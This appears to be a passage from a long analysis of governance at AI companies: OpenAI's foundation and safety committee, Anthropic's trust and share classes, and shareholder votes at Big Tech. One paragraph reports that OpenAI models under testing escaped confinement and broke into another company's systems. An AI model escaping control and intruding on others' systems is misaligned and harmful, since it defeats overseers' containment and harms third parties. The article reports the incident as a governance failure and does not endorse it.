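The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds ordinary equity, worth about $130 billion when the deal closed, and a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the power over directors. As long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, the company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change the mission, sell the business or its main assets, or create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for certain acquisitions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out these rights.

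The Foundation's equity stake is separate from its control of the board, so selling new shares dilutes the stake without weakening that control. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for the whole amount, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion, but the Foundation could still replace the entire board.

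The Foundation could also give up this power. The memorandum leaves that choice to the Foundation's directors, who must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control or any weakening of the Class N rights. This notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no veto, and the Foundation has to pay for any experts the office needs.

The settlement's most unusual rule requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, without the balancing that PBC law otherwise requires. Suppose that delaying a model by three months would cost $2 billion in sales and slightly reduce the risk of a major cyberattack. Another PBC's board could decide that the reduction wasn't worth $2 billion, but OpenAI's board may not consider the loss to shareholders when making that decision.

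Directors could still reach the same decision by appealing to the mission, arguing that revenue pays for safety research or that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals. The rule also applies only to "safety and security" issues, and Bracy points out that the company's charter doesn't define that phrase. A new feature that makes teenagers more attached to a chatbot could be a safety issue or a product decision, depending on who classifies it.

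The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this area. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security actions, and send the attorney general a copy. The committee's chairman, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Under OpenAI's procedures, however, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to intervene to stop a release.

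In the homework example, the schools could write to the committee about a September release, and the committee could delay the release until January if it considered the matter a safety issue. If the committee ignored them, the schools could complain to the attorneys general but couldn't enforce the memorandum themselves.

The Foundation has clearer powers than it did in 2023, and two state attorneys general now monitor how it uses them. But the settlement does not reduce the leverage of employees or computing suppliers. If a future board dismissed a popular chief executive, staff could write the same letter they wrote in 2023. The directors' best new argument for refusing to reverse the decision would be that an attorney general might question a reversal.

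### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, an early funder of the nonprofit who now runs a competitor, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024. He accused them of betraying the charity's mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. Altman rejected the offer at once, but it gave the attorneys general a public figure to help them judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price.

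The case went to trial in federal court in California in the spring of 2026 but did not undo the restructuring. By September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the Foundation still held its Class N shares and the company had not amended its charter.

The suit contributed to OpenAI's governance mainly by producing information. Kolter testified in May that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and had many other times held one up by asking questions or requesting data. He said nobody had pushed back. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is the best answer to Weissman so far, but it left out which models the committee delayed, for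 how long and why. Those details matter because two short delays with little effect on the business would not show that the committee could win a serious dispute.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave testimony that helps the critics. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". This was an odd description from the nonprofit's chairman, because the settlement gives the nonprofit the final say on safety.

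### The first year

The settlement required that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in sitting only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano only to the Foundation's board. Christiano also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

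That leaves nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards. If the Foundation ever considered replacing the company's directors, those nine would be voting on their own jobs. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that Hedley, speaking when the boards were identical except for Kolter, said the overlap undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, thinks the settlement is much stronger than the first plan, but she told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

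The overlap between the boards has some merit. The Harvard Law Review chapter suggests that the 2023 board misjudged the staff and Microsoft partly because it was so far from the daily business. Directors who sit on both boards are less likely to make that mistake. But the chapter also cites research on foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, suggesting that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps protect the mission. OpenAI has little such separation, with two independent directors out of eleven.

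Critics also object to the directors' other business interests. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors in office before Christiano's appointment had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, both OpenAI customers, and Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published on the settlement's first anniversary, adds that Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also lists OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares.

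These facts establish a conflict of interest, but they don't prove that anyone acted on it. The settlement requires most of the company's directors to be independent. Altman is the only director who works at OpenAI, so the company meets this requirement if "independent" only means not being an employee. If the term also covers business ties, the answer depends on whether running a large customer of OpenAI could compromise a director's judgement. Under the settlement, the company's own board decides that.

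In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confinement and broken into another company's systems. There is no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee had used its powers beforehand, or that anyone had told it about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. The committee's most discussed power, halting a release, would not have helped because the models were unreleased. It would have had to use its broader authority over how OpenAI develops and tests models, which requires much closer knowledge of daily work than reviewing a finished product does.

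A handful of part-time directors probably cannot have such knowledge without staff. The company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, and if they disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides. Yet Not For Private Gain found no sign in September that anyone worked full time on overseeing the company. The Foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March. Its website focuses largely on its grant programmes, such as those for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It planned to give away at least $1 billion in a year, about 0.5% of its wealth. US law would require a private foundation of that size to spend roughly ten times as much.

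The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", which seems fair on the evidence about the board. Its section on safety is less careful. The summary says OpenAI has dissolved four safety groups since the restructuring, but the fuller text says the closures took place over about two years, beginning with a team disbanded in 2024. The report card also criticises OpenAI for dropping "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, though critical of OpenAI, rates the company as compliant on its mission because the wording has not changed since the restructuring.

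In its own account, OpenAI emphasises what it has done to make its models safer. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI classified its Astra model as the first to reach a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which required stronger safeguards before release. It had already paused a significant part of the model's training and testing until the work met a higher security standard. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

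These are substantial steps, and pausing work on a flagship model is expensive. But they don't settle the argument about governance, because management could take or reverse all of them without any pressure from the Foundation. To judge the Foundation, outsiders would need to know what the committee asked for, when, and whether management had wanted to do something else. The annual public report that the settlement requires would be an obvious place to publish this. OpenAI had not issued its first report by September, when Not For Private Gain asked it to include the committee's record.

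### Going public

OpenAI intends to sell shares to the public, but has not given a date. In June 2026, Dina's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* described Altman as holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). Altman ruled out 2026 in September, saying that there was a lot to do on safety first, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). A delay into 2027 was already under discussion before he gave that reason, though the safety work may well have mattered. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, he repeated that OpenAI would go public at some point, but again gave no timetable, as the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *Anthropic上市前夕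 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026).

OpenAI could go public without ending the Foundation's control, because the Foundation can keep its Class N shares. Bracy and her co-author, Orson Aguilar, say that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. Their coalition has asked the US securities regulator to require OpenAI to explain what that means for investors, who would be buying shares in a company whose directors they can't elect and whose controlling owner must put its mission ahead of the share price.

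Listing would also make it far easier for those investors to sue over the directors' balancing duty, because the stake they need to sue would fall from about $17 billion, at the March valuation, to $2 million. The directors could reply that the charter forbids them to consider profits in safety decisions, so both sides would have a strong reason to argue in court about what counts as safety.

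## The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, before OpenAI, and the people who bought its shares can't choose most of its directors either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's co-founders control the election of the other three.

Unlike OpenAI, whose nonprofit existed before its business, Anthropic started as a company. It added the trust in 2023 by amending its charter when it closed a funding round.

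### How the trust works

Most trusts hold property for particular people, such as a family's children, who can take the trustees to court. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which holds property to advance a purpose. That purpose is the same as the company's, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who advised on the design. The original agreement let the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who had owned enough shares for long enough, but it did not give members of the public that power.

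The trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove directors. In 2023 they could elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached certain milestones. The board has since expanded, and the trust now has the right to elect four of its seven directors. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment, so a gradual start made sense.

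The trust's right to appoint a director has little effect while the seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. Jay Kreps, a software executive and one of the trust's four directors, had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted management on their own for more than four months.

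The founders helped select the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so the annual terms make each trustee accountable only to the other trustees.

Besides choosing directors, the trustees advise the board and management. The September charter also entitled the trust to advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice is weaker than a right of consent, but it gives the trustees time to press the directors they chose to act. The prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

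### Five classes of stock

The trust kept its four board seats when Anthropic went public, but control of nearly everything else changed. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders elected one. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders. The table shows the result, as described in Anthropic's prospectus.

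| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
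| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

Anthropic's Class N stock gives investors a financial stake and almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, which gives the OpenAI Foundation the power to appoint that company's whole board.

The founders' Class F share keeps its 50.1% no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues or how many of their own shares the founders give away. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. The pledge will do little to reduce their influence. Management may even keep control of the votes on some donated shares, since Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable agreements that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities.

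However, if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes. This is the only ordinary situation in which public shareholders could decide a vote.

As Lichtenberg explains, Class F disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1%. If only three remained, two of them could control every general shareholder vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

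### A risky release

Suppose Anthropic has built a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Management wants to release it next month with safeguards that the trustees think are too weak.

The trustees can't stop the release themselves, so they have to work through the board. It isn't clear that the board would get to vote on it. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on such a decision. Still, directors supervise the chief executive and can order a delay. The four elected by the trust would outvote the other three. If those four sided with management, the trust could remove them and elect four people who agreed with it, and the founders' 50.1% wouldn't count in that election.

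Formally, the trust would win a dispute because its Class T power lets it elect and remove directors. But it would first have to learn about the problem, agree on what to do, and find qualified people willing to join the board during a dispute. It had previously taken more than four months to fill one empty seat. The trust is therefore much better placed to win a long dispute over how Anthropic handles dangerous models than one over a launch next month, unless its directors already share its concerns.

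They would also hear good arguments against a delay. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a long delay to an important model might cost the company capital as well as sales. A director could also oppose the delay for the sake of the mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to build better ones. A director who believes that, and also believes that humanity is safer with Anthropic in the lead, will find it hard to vote for a delay.

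### A takeover offer

The trust is in a stronger position if someone tries to buy the company. If a buyer offered $125 a share, about 50% above the offering price, and every public shareholder wanted to sell, the merger would still need the board's approval and then a shareholder vote. The trust's four directors could refuse it, and because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they could cite harm to the public as their reason. If they approved it, the founders could still vote it down with their Class F shares.

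The bidder could bypass the board by buying Class A shares on the market, but this would be expensive and give it little control. Even if it bought all of them, it would hold 49.9% of the general vote and could elect directors only if the founders were deadlocked. It would then win three seats, and the trust would still have four.

A buyer who cares only about the technology might try to acquire a model instead of the company, which is presumably why the September charter required notice of such transfers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can block important decisions. It can do that through four votes on the board, but not through a right to notice.

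KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes what happens once the founders' Class F shares are gone. The board splits into three groups, and directors serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. This adds little protection as long as the trust elects four directors, because a hostile shareholder could not win a majority anyway. It would matter if the Class T share were gone too. The seven directors would be in groups of two, two and three, so a buyer would have to win two annual elections to replace four of them. Even then, the company's rules would bind the new board to its public benefit purpose, though the duty to balance that purpose against profit is very hard to enforce.

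### An attempt to dissolve the trust

This protection depends on the trust surviving, and critics have long doubted it would survive a serious disagreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from the website AI Lab Watch, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic had said only that doing so would take a large enough supermajority. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported that the charter sets a voting threshold for changing the trust's powers. It called this a small positive update but kept the original concerns.

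The objection was serious because, if a few big investors could remove the trustees whenever they disliked a decision, the trustees would avoid such decisions. Anthropic's defence was that the design was untried and might contain mistakes, so the company needed a way to fix them.

There are now several ways that someone might try to get rid of the trust or defeat it, and they have very different prospects.

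Under the September charter, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent and supermajority votes from several other share classes. The Class T share has no expiry date.

Public shareholders can't force the trust out through a general vote, because the founders outvote them. Amazon and Google, which hold Class N shares, have even less formal power.

The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to general shareholder matters, but not to the board seats the trust elects. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, a decision by the founders about those seats also needs the employees' support.

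Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The charter and the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its prospectus, govern the vote required to do so. Employees' formal voice comes from Class E stock, which carries voting rights only on limited matters.

The trust would probably lose to a united company but could resist almost anyone else, which is strange for a body meant to check the company. At OpenAI in 2023, about nine in ten employees signed a letter against the board and threatened to leave, and they won even though they had no votes. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and would also have votes. Many of them own stock, so they stand to gain from faster growth.

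The arrangement does restrain the founders, who would need to persuade employees, many of whom joined because of the company's stated concern for safety. Staff who thought the trust was right could refuse. Rijo notes that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, so anyone who quits in protest and joins another lab gives up their vote.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trust's power may therefore depend more on how long the seven founders, who are fairly young, stay at the company than on the wording of the charter.

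Outsiders learned much more about these rules on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus. Bilanz had described the trust's terms as undisclosed four days earlier, and the filing answered this complaint, the most common one about the trust. Some documents are still missing or incomplete. Before the listing, loops wanted Anthropic to publish a Voting Agreement that might have bound the trust's choice of directors. Rijo's list of the filed documents doesn't include one by that name, though agreements of this kind usually end when a company goes public. Anthropic also blacked out the revenue targets in its funding deal with Google, so outsiders can't work out how much a delayed model might cost Anthropic.

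The larger gap in public knowledge is what the trustees have advised, whether management listened, and whether the trustees have ever threatened to replace a director. No dispute between the trust and the company has become public. There may not have been one, or the trustees may have settled it quietly, and these possibilities would lead to very different conclusions about whether the trust works.

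### Who the trustees are

Four people held the trust's five seats when Anthropic filed its prospectus, as Lichtenberg reported:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. He was previously a managing director at GiveWell, which assesses how much good charities do.
- Richard Fontaine, a former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, heads a think tank called the Center for a New American Security.
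- Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He joined in the summer of 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, and joined in October.

The trustees are impressive people who could do other work if Anthropic stopped listening to them. Bernanke has experience at an institution that had to make unpopular decisions while politicians and markets pushed for easier ones. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs uses AI tools in his research every day.

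The list includes no specialist in AI safety, although Anthropic names that first among the trust's areas of expertise. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, left in 2024 for a government job and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees don't need to evaluate models themselves, since their main job is to pick directors. But in the dispute over the risky release, they would have to judge whether management's technical case was sound, and their information would come mostly from management.

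The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. A rule against owning shares is meant to ensure that trustees gain nothing by pleasing the company, but they could still gain a senior job there. A ban on working at Anthropic for two or three years after leaving the trust would address this with little downside.

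Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee. The trust was designed to make the board more independent of insiders, but its power has excused the company from an ordinary rule with the same aim.

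### Guardians without constituents

No trustee represents a particular group. Bernanke might think hard about workers, and Shah about patients in poor countries, but neither speaks for them. No union, school association or government nominated a trustee, and none can remove one. If schools wanted Anthropic to delay a model that could write students' homework, they could write to the trustees, but the trustees would have no duty to reply.

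Judged by who takes part, the trust resembles guardianship, not stakeholder governance, because some people look after the interests of others who have no vote. Guardianship is the best anyone can offer future people, but it is less convincing for teachers, writers and office workers, who could choose their own representatives.

The Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October, has the same limitation. The company is putting about 5% of its shares into the fund, or 846.8 million Class N shares, worth some $70 billion at the offering price. Anthropic says the fund will give to philanthropic organisations and may directly support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs to automation. $70 billion would be enough for a single payment of $20,000 to 3.5 million people. The fund's value will also tend to rise as Anthropic grows, which is when such workers are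 most likely to need it. But nobody has a right to be paid. The fund's shares also carry no votes and it is separate from the trust, so it could compensate people for a decision they had no part in making.

The case for insulated guardians is that the alternatives are worse. Directors who answer to shareholders tend to favour profit, as the evidence on company sales suggests. Directors elected by a dozen interest groups might bargain for those groups and neglect everyone else, or might never agree. A small body with no money at stake can look decades ahead and take unpopular positions. Societies already trust judges and central bankers to do this, for similar reasons.

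Anthropic's trustees choose one another and explain their decisions to nobody, whereas governments appoint judges and central bankers, legislatures can change their powers, and courts and central banks publish their reasons. Friedman objected to executives doing a government's job without answering to voters, and his objection seems to apply just as well to trustees whose whole job is to look after humanity. Frazier called selecting five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

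Well-meaning guardians may also do damage. Fried, a legal scholar whose work Fortune (2026) covered before Anthropic's listing, argues that OpenAI's nonprofit directors hurt both its investors and the mission they were protecting when they fired Altman, and that their attempt to make AI safer made it less safe overall. Fried preferred Anthropic's design because a supermajority of investors could end the trust if it went wrong.

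That is a fair reading of November 2023, but it rests heavily on one episode, in which OpenAI's directors acted suddenly and barely explained themselves. Anthropic's trustees act indirectly, by choosing directors, which makes an impulsive mistake less likely but also makes them slower when speed matters.

The possibility of an override is the best reply to the charge that the trustees answer to nobody, but it only partly answers it. Someone can stop the trustees if they become reckless or foolish. However, the people best placed to do so are the founders and employees, whose decisions the trust exists to check. They are more likely to use that power against a trustee who is too cautious than against one who never objects to anything, and nobody outside the company can do anything about a trust that objects too little.

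The trust could become more accountable without giving every affected group a veto. It could publish a yearly account of its advice and how Anthropic responded, leaving out security details. Outside bodies, such as a national academy of sciences or a federation of unions, could nominate one or two trustees. The trustees would still be free to use their own judgement, and one who disagreed with the others would no longer depend on them for another one-year term.

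## Shareholder votes and founder control at other AI companies

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have no nonprofit parent and no trust that picks their directors. An outsider who wants a formal say in their AI policy usually has to buy shares and file a shareholder proposal, a short request that shareholders vote on at the company's annual meeting. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold enough votes to defeat any such proposal.

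### How a proposal reaches the ballot

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, introduced the rule behind these votes, Rule 14a-8, in 1942, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Shareholder Engagement in Flux* (2026). To file a proposal under the rule, a shareholder must have held $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The company has to print the proposal in its proxy statement, the document that tells shareholders what they will be voting on. Without the rule, the filer would have to pay to contact the other shareholders.

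Shareholder proposals are usually advisory because state law gives the board the job of managing the company. A proposal that ordered the board to act could be unlawful, so filers request a report or a change of policy, and the board can ignore the request even if a majority votes for it. Companies may also exclude proposals about their ordinary business from the proxy statement, unless the proposals raise a significant social issue. For example, an association of schools that owned enough stock could request a report on how AI homework tools affect pupils, but it would probably fail to get a vote on moving one product's release from September to January.

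Companies that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal used to send their reasons to SEC staff, who would say whether they objected. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains that the staff stopped answering nearly all of these requests in November 2025 and the rest in August 2026. Shareholders who think a company has wrongly excluded their proposal now have to sue. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* reports five such lawsuits in a single month, compared with fewer than thirty in the previous fifty years.

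Amazon's ballot shows how much the SEC staff's review of proposals mattered. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals. SEC staff agreed with it about five, filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting. Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal that year, and Meta none.

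In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, the federal rule on shareholder proposals, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. If the rule is rescinded, state law and each company's own rules would determine who can file. Texas already lets companies require filers to own $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, which would rule out most of the small funds and religious investors that file AI proposals. Haynes Boone's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Reviews* (2026) predicts that opponents will challenge any rescission in court.

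### The AI proposals of 2025 and 2026

AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together reached double digits for the first time in 2026. But Glass Lewis found that average support fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The table shows the main proposals, with figures from Glass Lewis, Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of Alphabet's filings. The last column assumes that all holders of ten-vote shares voted against the proposals, and estimates support among the other shareholders.

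| Company | Subject of the proposal | Support in 2026 | Support without ten-vote shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet | Risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet | Meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 7.3% | 23% |
| Alphabet | Making the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 12% |
| Alphabet | Water use in AI development | 1.5% | 5% |
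| Meta | Oversight of data used in AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta | Meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 6.9% | 22% |
| Meta | Data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Amazon | Meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 18.4% | No such shares |
| Amazon | An AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% | No such shares |

Support for the repeated proposals barely changed. In 2025, the training data proposal had received 12.3% at Alphabet and 9.9% at Meta, and the climate proposal 20.1% at Amazon. Amazon's shareholders also rejected a proposal that year for stronger board oversight of AI's risks to human rights, as GeekWire reported.

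The training data proposal came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group. It covered "unethical or improper usage of external data", so it could help writers whose books companies used without permission, even though few of those writers own enough stock to file a proposal themselves.

The climate proposal asked each company to report how it would keep its emissions promises while AI and data centres use much more energy. All three boards replied that they already disclosed enough, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Support for the proposal is similar at all three companies in the last column of the table, although the other figures make Amazon's investors look much keener on it than Alphabet's or Meta's.

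The worker council would have given stakeholders a more direct voice than any other proposal in the table, but it received only about 0.001% of the vote. That is suspiciously low, since even the least popular proposal at Alphabet, on "viewpoint diversity", received 0.16%. The result may reflect how the proposal came before the meeting more than what investors think of worker councils.

At Microsoft, where no shareholder has control, a proposal can pass if it persuades enough investors.

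### The arithmetic of dual-class stock

If a founder opposes a proposal, its support equals the other shareholders' share of the votes multiplied by the proportion of those votes in favour. For example, if the founder has 61% of the votes and 80% of the remaining 39% favour the proposal, it gets 0.39 × 0.80, or about 31%.

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists him as controlling 341.8 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. These make up about 13.5% of the company's shares but, with a few ordinary shares, give him 60.8% of the votes. His share of the votes cast is even larger because some other shareholders don't vote.

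In May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal to phase out this system and give every share one vote:

- Shareholders cast 4.96 billion votes for or against.
- Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion of these, or 68.9%, if he voted all his shares.
- Everyone else cast the other 1.54 billion, or 31.1%.
- The proposal received 1.31 billion votes, about 85% of the votes that weren't Zuckerberg's.

The official result was therefore 0.311 × 0.85, or about 26.5%. If every voter except Zuckerberg had supported the proposal, it would still have received only 31.1%. The calculation safely assumes that Zuckerberg voted against, because the total in favour was less than half of his holding.

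At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control about 53% of the votes. A similar proposal there received 31.1% of the vote, which implies support from an estimated 96% of votes outside the ten-vote class.

By the same method, about 55% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's opposed re-electing John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, to Meta's board. Elkann kept his seat with 83% of the total vote.

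Outsiders have to estimate this because Meta doesn't publish results by class of share. The Illinois Treasurer argued for publishing them, calling the request modest and saying that Meta had not identified any material burden (available from the investor coalition ICCR, 2026). That proposal also failed. It won 20% of all votes, but about 65% of the votes that weren't Zuckerberg's.

Meta's board defends the system by saying that it lets the company focus on the long term. The argument has some merit, since Zuckerberg could delay a dangerous model for a year, at great cost, and investors couldn't remove him for it. But they also couldn't make him delay it, so the public's safety depends on the judgement of one person it didn't choose.

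### What a losing vote can achieve

Only about 7% of the shareholder proposals that went to a vote in the US in 2026 won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Filing a proposal can still be useful, because the board has to explain its opposition in writing and the company may offer a concession if the filer withdraws the proposal before the vote. Large investors can also raise issues with a company in private. Meta met with more than fifty shareholders, who together held about 40% of its shares, and lists AI among the main topics.

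Cases where an AI proposal changed what a company did are harder to find. The best candidate is the proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* takes this as evidence that the proposal influenced the company. A lawsuit is a much better explanation, because Alphabet had already agreed to create such a committee to settle a case in which shareholders accused its leaders of exposing it to antitrust penalties.

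Filers can also resubmit a proposal, although founders' votes make this harder. A company can exclude a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if the latest result was below 15%. The training data proposal received 12.2% on its second attempt, so Alphabet could exclude it in 2027. To reach 15%, the filers would have needed about 47% of the votes outside the ten-vote class. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that the proposal will qualify for 2027, but that would be right only if the 5% threshold for proposals with one earlier vote still applied.

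### The duty to monitor

Shareholders can also go to court if a board ignores a serious danger. Directors of a Delaware corporation must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's most important risks, and must respond to the warnings it produces. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company.

The leading modern example is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people died after eating its contaminated ice cream. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, even though this is one of the most important risks for a company that sells only food. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors to proceed.

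*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that the safety of AI products is becoming a legal risk for boards. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that had harmed a teenage user, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta. Meta earns that much revenue in about eleven minutes, but once juries start treating a design as unreasonably dangerous, directors can't easily dismiss the danger as an ordinary business matter, and a board that has no way to monitor it is in a weak position.

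The duty of oversight gives directors a personal reason to ask questions, because Delaware treats a breach as disloyalty and a company's charter can't excuse directors from paying damages for disloyalty. A shareholder proposal about a danger might also help a later plaintiff show that the board knew of the danger.

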